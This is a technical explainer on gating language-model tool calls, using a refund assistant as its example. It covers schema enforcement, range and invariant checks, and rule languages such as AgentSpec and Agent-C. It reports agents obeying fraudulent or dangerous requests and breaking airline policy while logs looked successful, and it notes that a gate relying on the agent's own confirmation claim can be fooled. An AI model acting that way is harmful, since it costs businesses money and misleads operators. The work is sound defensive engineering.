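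Even with a fully supported schema, an output can be incomplete if the model reaches the request's token limit and stops in the middle of the object. A strict parser rejects the fragment because the closing bracket is missing. Some JSON libraries add missing brackets automatically, which would be dangerous here. If the amount were the last field and the output stopped after the 6 of 60, the repaired proposal would be a valid refund of $6.

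A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons and return a refusal instead of the JSON. OpenAI's service puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's service reports the response as successful but gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so the shop's program has to check that reason before it reads the output.

### Which keywords the providers enforce

The two companies' current documentation differs most on numeric bounds. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists them among the keywords its service supports, except for *fine-tuned* models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its service doesn't enforce numeric bounds during generation.

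| Keyword | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `type`, `enum` | supported | supported, but capital letters in `enum` values may differ |
| `required` | must name every field | supported, with a limit of 24 optional fields per request |
| `additionalProperties` | must be false | must be false |
| `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | supported, except for fine-tuned models | not supported |
| `pattern` | supported, except for fine-tuned models | simple patterns only |
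| `minLength`, `maxLength` | not on the supported list | not supported |
| `minItems`, `maxItems` | supported, except for fine-tuned models | only `minItems` of 0 or 1 |

Anthropic's service returns an error if it receives a schema containing `maximum: 100`. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid the error by removing the bound and adding it to the field's description, which the model reads as an instruction. Some library functions then check the finished output against the original schema, but others don't. With those that don't, the programmer sees no error, but the $100 limit is only a sentence in the prompt.

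AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists numeric bounds as unsupported, while dottxt, a vendor of constrained-decoding software, lists them as supported. Databricks' *Structured outputs* warns that its service doesn't enforce limits such as `maxLength`. Length limits seem to be the most neglected, although overlong text was the second most common failure in Verma's study.

If the shop's code compares the reason with "not_delivered" and Anthropic's service returns "Not_delivered", the comparison fails because of the capital letter, and the service reports no error. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing such values.

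Even if a provider enforces bounds, the shop can leave `maximum` out of the schema it sends and check it only in the gate. More proposals will then fail, but the shop will see the erroneous $450 proposal instead of paying out $45.

### Correct form with wrong content

An output that matches its schema can still be wrong, and several recent benchmarks measure how often this happens. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, built OrderBench, a set of 300 invented restaurant orders with answers worked out in advance. Four open models turned each order into a JSON object twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's schema enforcement, making 2,400 calls in all. Each object could mark the order as "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected for safety". *Semantic success* required every item, quantity, size, change and dietary restriction to be correct. An *unsafe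 acceptance* was an accepted order that the restaurant must not carry out, such as one that conflicts with an allergy or contains something not on the menu.

These are the results with enforcement switched on:

| Model | Schema validity | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
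| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema raised Llama's schema validity from 68.7% to 100% and cut its unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. It made no clear difference to either measure of content for GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which always produced valid objects even without enforcement.

The semantic scores look worse than the practical results would be, because leaving out a default size counts as a failure. The orders came from templates with a menu of seven items, so the rates may not carry over to a real restaurant. Three of the models are also small by current standards. Li concludes that a program should check the object against the menu and the safety rules before it executes anything. This would catch some of the errors. When a customer asked for a burger with pineapple, for example, Qwen3 accepted the order although the menu offers no pineapple, and a menu lookup would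 have stopped it. Another customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3 put avocado in both. That order would pass the check because the kitchen can make two bowls with avocado, so finding the mistake requires reading what the customer wrote.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) compared 21 newer models on a task closer to office work. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to fill the fields with facts from the text. On 5,000 records built from Wikipedia passages, most models complied with the schema more than 95% of the time, but the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the individual values exactly right. The best score was 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on long transcripts of meetings with several speakers.

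Exact matching is a strict test. "United States" scores zero if the expected answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order can score zero on every item. In one meeting record, the product's target age was "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". The lower age is wrong, but "15 to 35" without the word "years" would have scored zero too. GLM-4.7 scores 88.4% on the Wikipedia records under a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for shared words. The team works for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on those records with 82.1%, so an independent replication would be useful.

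### Whether forced formats lower the quality of answers

Researchers disagree about whether a forced format makes a model's answers worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt, on the dottxt blog, blamed the drop on poor prompts and badly built schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the disputed tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their schema put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, which let the model work through the problem before answering. Every engine they used to enforce the format matched or beat unconstrained output. With one of these engines, Guidance, the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark's code, so that engine's good results need an independent check.

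*The Constraint Tax* (Jaideep Ray, 2026) found large losses in accuracy in very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted simple puzzles, either with a prompt that asked for JSON or with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

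However, without enforcement, many of the correct answers were in malformed JSON that software couldn't have used. With enforcement, the share of outputs that were both usable and correct went from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The clearer drawback is that errors became harder to detect, because a validator catches malformed JSON but passes a valid object with a wrong answer on to the next check. The share of all outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

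In a further test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This result is strange, because a mask allows every token of a compliant output and so should barely change the choices of a model that complies without it. The loss more likely comes from a restriction outside the schema, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing, or from a software fault. Ray found that the accuracy of one small model depended on which of two programs ran it, and that one of these programs needed a repair before it worked on his hardware. The same model gave more correct answers with enforcement than without.

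For larger models, the measured effects are small. In OrderBench, GPT-OSS's semantic success was 1.7 percentage points lower with enforcement, with an uncertainty range from 5.0 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Singh and colleagues compared three commercial models on the meeting transcripts, using only 115 records, and found that enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Verma's study of nine models didn't check whether answers were correct, so it can't show whether enforcement affects correctness. It did find that without enforcement, anywhere from a few percent to most of the attempts failed.

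The model's size and whether it can reason before answering seem to matter more than the format. In Ray's small comparison of four models, accuracy was 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for a rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards. The shop could add a short "explanation" field before the amount. With Anthropic's service, it would also have to make this field required, because the service writes required fields first and would otherwise put the explanation after the amount. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

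### Required fields and invented values

The schema at the start of this section can force the model to invent content, because all three fields are required and none accepts a value meaning "unknown". Suppose a customer writes "I want my money back for the lamp" without an order number, and the program requires a completed refund form for every message. When the model reaches the `order_id` field, the mask allows only digits. Even if the model assigns 99% of its probability to "unknown", renormalising scales the remaining 1% up to 100%, and the model writes four digits.

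An invented order number is fairly easy to catch, because the gate can check whether the order exists and belongs to the customer. A wrong value in the `reason` field is harder to catch. A customer who simply dislikes the lamp fits none of "damaged", "not_delivered" and "returned", but the model has to pick one. If it picks "damaged", the shop's records contain a damage claim that nobody made. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and can make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

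The providers' technical limits push programmers towards this mistake. OpenAI requires every field to be required. Anthropic allows optional fields, but it recommends making fields required where possible, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. The usual solution is to keep the field required and let it hold an explicit empty value, which JSON calls `null`:

```json
"order_id": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
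"reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned", "other", "unknown"]}
```

The pattern applies only to strings, so `null` passes and any order number still needs four digits. Anthropic allows up to 16 fields with alternative types like this one per request, which is enough for a refund. The shop could also let the model ask the customer a question instead of calling the refund tool, since the schema applies only once the model starts a call.

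The gate then needs a rule for the new values. A proposal with no order number can't lead to a payment, and the program should prompt the customer for the number. It shouldn't fill in the customer's latest order, since that would replace the model's guess with another guess.

Offering the option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. OrderBench's schema included the status "needs clarification", which was the correct choice when an order included an item that wasn't on the menu. With schema enforcement on, the four models together accepted the order in 51.7% of these cases. GPT-OSS chose correctly in all of them and Gemma 2 in none.

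## Range checks on single values

Range checks test one value at a time, and the simplest use fixed bounds, like the shop's limit of $100 per refund. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model chooses the temperatures at which a simulated building starts heating and cooling. The program accepts heating temperatures only from 12 to 23.25 °C and cooling temperatures only from 23.25 to 30 °C.

A bound can also depend on a reference value that the gate looks up. For example, the shop could cap the refund for an item at its price. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) describes a simulated stock market with language-model traders, where order prices must stay within 10% of the previous day's closing price. In *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of controls on trading agents, one gate rejects some orders larger than twice the market's "reference depth", a measure of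 how much other traders are offering to buy or sell.

Relative bounds adapt to each case, but the reference value may change after the check. *TradeGauntlet* has a second gate that caps an account's total waiting orders, again relative to depth. This gate runs only when the account submits an order, so the account's waiting orders can exceed the cap if other traders withdraw their orders.

A rate-of-change limit restricts how far or how often a setting can move. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let their program switch a building's chillers, the machines that cool its water, at most once every two hours. A shop that let a model adjust prices could limit each change to 5%. Ten increases in a row would still raise a price by 63%, so a rate-of-change limit also needs a fixed bound on the value itself.

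Finally, the gate can check whether a value is on a list, such as the shop's list of orders. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The agent's program rejects trades in any contract that isn't on an approved list. But a value on the list can still be wrong. If the model writes order 7713 instead of 7731, that may be another customer's order, so the gate still has to check who owns it.

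### Converting the value before the check

Before the gate compares an amount with $100, it has to convert the amount to a number in a known unit. Programs compare text character by character, so the text "1000" comes before "84", and a $1,000 refund would pass an $84 limit. The conversion also has to follow the local notation, because "1.200" means twelve hundred in Germany and just over one in the United States.

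Payment programs often, but not always, take amounts in cents. If the gate reads 6000 as cents and the payment program reads it as dollars, the gate approves $60 and the customer gets $6,000. Mixing up currencies causes similar errors. A limit of 100 allows less than a dollar if the order is in yen and more than $300 if it is in Kuwaiti dinars. The shop needs a limit for each currency, and the gate should take the currency from the order record.

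Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from their safety limits. Even when the units match, two sensors can give different readings. In one building, the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. A chiller set to 47 °F therefore produced water that measured 45 °F at the main pipe, exactly at the limit. A gate that applied the limit to the chiller's setting would have blocked that setting unnecessarily.

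The gate should also reject negative amounts, infinity and NaN ("not a number", which computers use for undefined results). A refund of −$50 on order 7731 would bring the recorded total back to zero and make room for another $84. Standard JSON doesn't allow infinity or NaN, but Python's built-in JSON reader accepts both. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value returns false, so the rule "reject if the amount is above 100" lets NaN through, while "allow only if the amount is above 0 and at most 100" stops it.

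Conversion is much harder if the input is free text. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested language models on consumers' questions about when they can safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. Because the dosing rules are explicit, it also tested a simple program that extracted the drug, dose and time with text patterns and applied the rules. The program could process only 38 of the questions (16.5%) and got 34.2% of those right. A refund assistant avoids this problem by having the model fill in separate fields, although the model may misread the customer's message.

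### Choosing a bound

The shop can use its records to choose the limit. Suppose staff have confirmed 10,000 past refunds as legitimate, and 40 of them were above $100. With a $100 limit, the gate would have sent those 40, or 0.4%, to a person. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes. The shop could lose at most $100 on any single refund that the assistant makes on its own. If 600 of the refunds were above $50, a $50 limit would halve that maximum loss per refund but take 50 hours of staff time.

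The better limit depends on how often the model proposes wrong amounts and how large they are. The shop can't learn this from past refunds by human staff, so it needs a trial period in which it records the model's proposals without paying them.

The records may also undercount the customers who have a valid claim above $100. If the staff already had a $100 limit, they made hardly any larger refunds, so 40 is too low an estimate. The estimate also becomes outdated if the shop starts to sell furniture. It helps to look at which refunds exceed the limit. If 35 of the 40 were for winter coats, a separate $200 limit for coats might remove most of the extra work without loosening the limit on anything else.

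A limit on single refunds doesn't prevent the model from paying $120 as two refunds of $60, which takes a cumulative cap.

### Large errors and plausible errors

Suppose the shop owes a customer $24 for a broken mug, on an order with no earlier refunds for which she paid $90. These are some amounts that the model might propose by mistake:

| Mistake | Proposed refund | Fixed limit of $100 | Limit at the mug's price of $24 |
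|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point slips two places | $2,400 | rejected | rejected |
| Decimal point slips one place | $240 | rejected | rejected |
| Digits swapped | $42 | allowed | rejected |
| Decimal point slips the other way | $2.40 | allowed | allowed |

The fixed limit allows $42 because plenty of legitimate refunds are for $42. In general, a range check catches errors that produce an unusual value and misses errors that produce a plausible one. If the correct amount is x, the limit is U and the mistake multiplies the amount by k, the gate rejects the proposal only if

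> k > U / x.

For the mug, U / x is 100 / 24, so the gate passes any refund up to about 4.2 times the correct amount. For a $5 refund, U / x is 20, so the gate passes a misplaced decimal point that turns $5 into $50. Small refunds therefore have the least protection relative to their size, though the loss can never exceed $100.

The price of the mug is a much tighter limit, and it catches the swapped digits. It works less well for partial refunds. If the shop owes the customer $24 for a scratch on a $60 lamp, both limits allow $42. Neither limit catches the mistakenly low refund of $2.40, because a refund of that size is sometimes right.

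Language models also make mistakes other than typing errors. If the model reads the wrong line of the order and refunds a $42 scarf instead of the mug, the amount still matches a real price on the order, so comparing it with the order's prices won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the gate would need a reliable record of which item the customer complained about.

### Rejecting or clamping

When a value is out of range, the gate can reject it or *clamp* it, replacing it with the nearest allowed value. Suppose the shop owes a customer $8.40 on a $120 order, and the model proposes $840. If the gate rejects the proposal, the shop pays nothing for now and has a record of the mistake. If the gate clamps the amount to the $100 limit, the refund passes all the later checks and the customer gets $91.60 too much. Clamping makes the error harder to notice, because the payment record shows an ordinary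 $100 refund. The decoding mask in the previous section had the same effect when it turned $450 into $45.

Clamping can turn a value that isn't a number into a payment. Programmers often write the clamp in Python as `max(0, min(100, amount))`. If the amount is NaN, this returns 100, the largest refund the shop allows. Changing the inner call to `min(amount, 100)` makes it return 0, because Python's `min` keeps its first value unless a later one is smaller, and every less-than comparison with NaN is false.

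Clamping is easier to justify in physical control, where equipment always needs some setting and the next correction comes soon. *ThermoLLM* clamps its fallback temperatures to the permitted bounds, and the model makes a new plan every 15 minutes. Lowering a heating temperature from 24 °C to 23.25 °C does little harm. But clamping can also hide a nonsensical fallback, such as heating up to 26 °C and cooling down to 20 °C, which would run both systems at once. Clamping would set both values to 23.25 °C, and *ThermoLLM* would then separate them slightly to keep heating below cooling, producing a valid pair of settings. Operators can still notice such faults because the program logs validation failures and the source of each action.

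Downstream systems can also clamp values. In the buildings Luo and colleagues studied, the building management system could modify a setting before passing it to the equipment. A controller that learns from its past actions may then attribute the result to a setting the equipment never received. Reading the value back after writing it reveals the difference.

The shop has little reason to clamp refunds to $100. A customer can wait a few hours for the right amount, and nobody has reason to think $100 is what the shop owes.

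### Checks on medical text

Amazon Pharmacy has used list checks on a larger scale in MEDIC, a system that turns doctors' notes into clear directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily" (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*). Hundreds of rules first convert abbreviations and misspellings to standard wording. A small language model picks out the parts of the direction, including the verb, the dose and the frequency. Ordinary code then compares these parts with a drug catalogue and assembles the sentence.

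MEDIC's code stops without suggesting a direction if any part of the direction conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet. It also stops if the model finds two values for the same part, or if essential information such as the frequency is missing. A pharmacy technician then writes the direction without MEDIC's help.

On 1,200 test prescriptions, these checks stopped MEDIC in about 20% of cases. Amazon rounded this figure to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the true rate could be from 10% to 30%. Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions and run without the checks. Across all the prescriptions, this model's suggestions would have caused 1.51 times as many *near misses* (errors that a pharmacist catches before they reach the patient) as MEDIC's. But where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model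 had only 0.58 times as many. MEDIC therefore did better overall because it stopped on difficult cases, not because it wrote better directions. The stronger model might do better than MEDIC if it had the same checks.

In live use, near misses involving directions were 33% lower with MEDIC than with Amazon's previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. MEDIC also replaced the old model as well as adding checks. The language models in the study are now old.

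MEDIC also catches some plausible errors by comparing each part of the typed direction with the doctor's original. If a technician types "20 mg once daily" when the doctor prescribed 20 mg of methotrexate once weekly, the patient could die, yet "daily" is a normal frequency. The comparison flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors, though Pais and colleagues report that its accuracy in live use differed. It did worse on verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue was incomplete. A list check depends on someone maintaining the list, and Amazon updates its catalogue daily because regulators keep approving new products.

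Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, built a check for invented drug names. Their model translated Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English for the drug company GSK. The program used a dictionary to find the drugs in both texts and flagged any that appeared in only one. Checking only that each drug was in the dictionary would have missed any real drug that the model inserted but the patient never took.

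In a random sample of 20 reports, the check caught every drug name that the model had made up. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the system was a proof of concept. The check didn't recognise misspelled names, and it missed a misspelling if the translation also contained the correct spelling. A similar check on side effects flagged many terms even in human translations, perhaps because side effects often have everyday names.

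More recent work on clinical models also found that outputs can pass the rules and still be wrong. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five rule-based gates around several language models. The gates go beyond range checks and cover such things as required fields and permitted actions. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 2,935 scenarios based on hospital records, no output that reached the user broke the coded rules when the system could withhold doubtful answers and refer them to a clinician. A physician then reviewed 30 outputs that the gates had allowed and rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug. With a single reviewer and only 30 outputs, the true share of potentially harmful outputs could plausibly be from 7%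 to 34%.

### Cooling systems and their successors

The best-known industrial example predates today's language models. In 2018, Google put a neural network in control of the cooling at several data centres. The network predicted energy use and chose new settings every five minutes, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). A program in the cloud checked the settings against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again against its own. Google kept the limits narrower than necessary, giving up some savings for safety. It still reported average energy savings of around 30%, although this figure comes from its own blog.

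Luo and colleagues later adapted the method to two commercial sites. At one of them, the chilled water temperature could be set between 40 and 52 °F and the condenser pump flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute. In all, the program had to satisfy 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the constraints on settings by discarding forbidden values, but could only predict whether sensor readings would stay within their limits, because future temperatures also depend on the weather and the number of people in the building.

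Choosing the bounds took a lot of work because the building managers had never had to write them all down. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted setting. The engineers also compared the program's choices with those of the old rule-based controller and found that the old controller was using good settings that the new limits forbade. After they relaxed some limits, the program used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The shop could find overly tight limits the same way by running past legitimate refunds through the gate.

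Fixed bounds remain common in newer systems. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a learned home-heating controller with a rule that forbids settings below 17 °C. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a September 2026 review, stated that no current prototype had code to enforce constraints on the language model. *ThermoLLM* had already enforced constraints this way in simulation, but the statement was more accurate for real equipment.

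A month later, Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, reported on language-model agents that changed settings on a real plant for drying air. Each command passes through a fixed series of checks:

1. The setting is on the list that the agent may change in this run.
2. The new value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has changed the plant's settings recently.
4. The change respects the plant's own absolute limits, its maximum step, its hourly and cumulative limits on change, and the waiting time between changes.

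The program then writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. All the runs used the checks, so the result shows that agents can do useful work under them, but not how much damage the checks prevented.

In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 systems that let language models trade options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). Of the 22 that could place orders, only 10 enforced a limit outside the model before a trade. They relied on public code and documentation, so some of the other 12 may have undisclosed limits.

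## Invariant checks across records and over time

An invariant depends on other records as well as on the proposal, so *Reason Less, Verify More* defines a gate as a function of three inputs:

> g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

For the refund assistant, this function could look as follows in simplified Python:

```python
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool in READ_ONLY_TOOLS:
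        return "allow"
    if tool != "refund":
        return "reject: unknown tool"
    order = state.orders[args.order_id]
    for rule in (total_conserved, transition_allowed,
                 confirmed_first, under_daily_cap):
        if not rule(args, order, state):
            return "reject: " + rule.__name__
    return "allow"
```

The gate allows look-ups, which change nothing, and rejects any other tool that has no rules. A refund that passes the schema and range checks must then satisfy four rules.

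### Four invariants for refunds

The $84 limit on order 7731 is a *conserved total*: the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.

```python
def refunded_so_far(order):
    return sum(r.amount for r in order.refunds if r.status != "failed")

def total_conserved(args, order, state):
    return refunded_so_far(order) + args.amount <= order.paid
```

The sum includes refunds that the payment company has accepted but not yet paid out. Otherwise a customer could collect a second refund while the first is on its way. The shop should also store amounts in whole cents. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, so the gate could reject the last valid refund on an order.

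An order also has a status, such as "delivered" or "disputed", and a refund changes it. A table of *allowed state transitions* lists the statuses that can follow each one.

```python
NEXT = {
    "delivered":       ["partly_refunded", "refunded"],
    "lost":            ["partly_refunded", "refunded"],
    "partly_refunded": ["partly_refunded", "refunded"],
    "refunded":        [],
    "disputed":        [],
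}

def transition_allowed(args, order, state):
    full = refunded_so_far(order) + args.amount == order.paid
    new = "refunded" if full else "partly_refunded"
    return new in NEXT.get(order.status, [])
```

If the customer disputes the charge for order 7731 with the bank, this rule blocks the $30 refund even though $34 is still available, because the bank may return the same money. The last line blocks refunds for any status missing from the table. If a programmer forgets to add a status, customers with valid claims will therefore be refused refunds and report the problem.

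Some steps have a *required order*. Suppose the customer must press a button to confirm the amount before the shop pays.

```python
def confirmed_first(args, order, state):
    return any(e.kind == "customer_confirmed"
               and e.order_id == args.order_id
               and e.amount == args.amount
               and not e.used
               for e in state.events)
```

The check must match the confirmation to the refund's order and amount. Otherwise, a $10 confirmation on another order could authorize a $30 refund on this one. The shop's website records the confirmation when the customer presses the button, and the payment program marks it as used so that it can't authorize another refund.

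Finally, a *cumulative cap* limits what one customer can receive in a day across all orders.

```python
def under_daily_cap(args, order, state):
    since = state.clock.now() - hours(24)
    recent = sum(r.amount for r in state.refunds
                 if r.customer_id == order.customer_id
                 and r.status != "failed" and r.time > since)
    return recent + args.amount <= 200
```

This version looks back over 24 hours, because a cap per calendar day would let a customer collect $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after it.

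### What four gates did for an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* measured the effect of rules like these on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Many of the airline's tools accept any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the airline's policy forbids cancelling that fare. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempted 50 tasks five times each and succeeded in 74 of the 250 attempts (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so the log would have looked like a successful conversation to an operator.

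The team then added four gates. They blocked any change to the number of passengers, baggage changes that broke the allowance rules, changes to records that the model hadn't read in that session, and cancellations ruled out by the fare, the timing, the insurance or an already flown segment. Success rose to 105 of 250 attempts, or 42.0%. The uncertainty range for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new random seeds per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

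Here the gates made the agent both safer and more useful, because a forbidden cancellation also made the task a failure. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five attempts with gates, compared with 8% without them. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several model settings, agents with gates solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts and agents without gates in at most 1 of 16, because the gate read the booking time from the database.

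The same gates raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. The team didn't repeat this run, and the low end of the range for the gain is 0.4 points. It is clearer that the stronger model still made calls that broke the rules, because the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 attempts. On three tasks where the gates intervened, the model did worse with them than without them.

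In an audit of the individual gates, results varied widely. The team counted a gate's rejection of a change as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids that change.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares (tested, but not one of the four) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
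| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate shows that a simple written rule can be wrong almost every time it intervenes. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing any other gate raised it, though this may be noise. The cancellation gate's perfect record over 161 interventions is weaker evidence than 161 separate cases would be, because the count includes repeated runs of the same tasks and a model can propose a rejected call again. In one task, the gate kept rejecting the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five runs without finding a permitted alternative.

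The gates didn't help in the benchmark's shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules and return an error when a call breaks one. On eight tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 in 64 attempts. The drop is within the margin of error, but most of it came from a bug in a gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, BFCL, a gate that checked whether the called tool existed never fired in 200 tasks.

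The team lists further limitations. The gates helped on only one benchmark, and the team tested them on the same tasks it had when it wrote them. The new seeds rule out luck, but the gates may still fit these 50 tasks especially well. The team also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each rejection rather than from the block. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks picked because they provoke violations.

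### AgentSpec, a language of triggers and conditions

The shop's four rules are ordinary functions. A rule language gives such rules a common form, so that people can read them in one place and a single program can run them all. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example asks the user before a bank transfer to anyone outside the family. A refund rule on the same pattern would be:

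```text
rule @refund_over_limit
trigger refund
check !total_conserved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, the program evaluates the condition. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the total would exceed the amount paid, the system asks a person whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the model examine its own plan, though this last option would make the outcome depend on a model again. The Python function `total_conserved` does the arithmetic, and somebody still has to write it correctly.

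Wang and colleagues tested their own system in three settings. In one, they gave an agent 750 instructions to write risky code, from 25 categories such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The reported rate of over 90% matches these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent hadn't written the requested flaw. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. They had also written the rules for these 25 categories, so the test gives little evidence about other risks.

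In the second setting, a household robot agent received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Self-driving software with rules complied with traffic law in every scenario, though only eight were tested. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

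OpenAI's o1 model also drafted rules, which caught 87% of the risky code. Some of its rules covered only the files named in the examples it had seen. Others were far too broad. One banned all pouring, which prevented the robot from watering a plant.

### Agent-C, a language for sequences

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a language for rules about the order of actions. Its main building blocks state that something must happen before or after something else, always, or at least once. A rule that the assistant must identify the customer before a refund could look like this:

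```text
before(
  refund(order_id = o), True,
  f: find_customer(email = .*),
  output(f) == state(owner_of(o))
)
```

The word `True` means that the rule applies to every refund. `output(f)` is the result of the earlier look-up, and `state(...)` reads the shop's records. In logical notation, the rule is

> ∀t: call(t) = refund → ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_customer and output(t′) = owner(t),

where owner(t) is the owner of the order in the refund at time t. For every refund, there must be an earlier look-up that returned this owner. Looking up some other customer isn't enough.

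Agent-C adds each proposed call to a list of all calls so far. It translates the list and the rules into one logical formula, then uses a solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be true. If no continuation of the list could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. This is essentially the test that Ray's theorem requires of a gate. With an open model, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of a call, but a model behind a company's interface has to generate the whole call again.

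The team tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. These are the results for the 115 retail tasks, where "completed" means that the agent finished the task without breaking a rule:

| Model | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
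| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Every run with Agent-C obeyed the rules, which its design nearly guarantees. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, though it is small for the two stronger models. In 17 further retail tasks with hostile customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. One of these customers demanded that a refund for a card payment go to her PayPal account.

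The rule against this fraud shows how hard it is to translate a policy into a check. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card on the customer's account. The published condition only tests whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so it would accept a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns it.

A rule that requires the customer's consent can't always verify it. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` to record the user's approval. The agent itself calls this tool, so a rule that checks for the record relies on the model's claim that the user approved. The shop's confirmation button avoids this problem.

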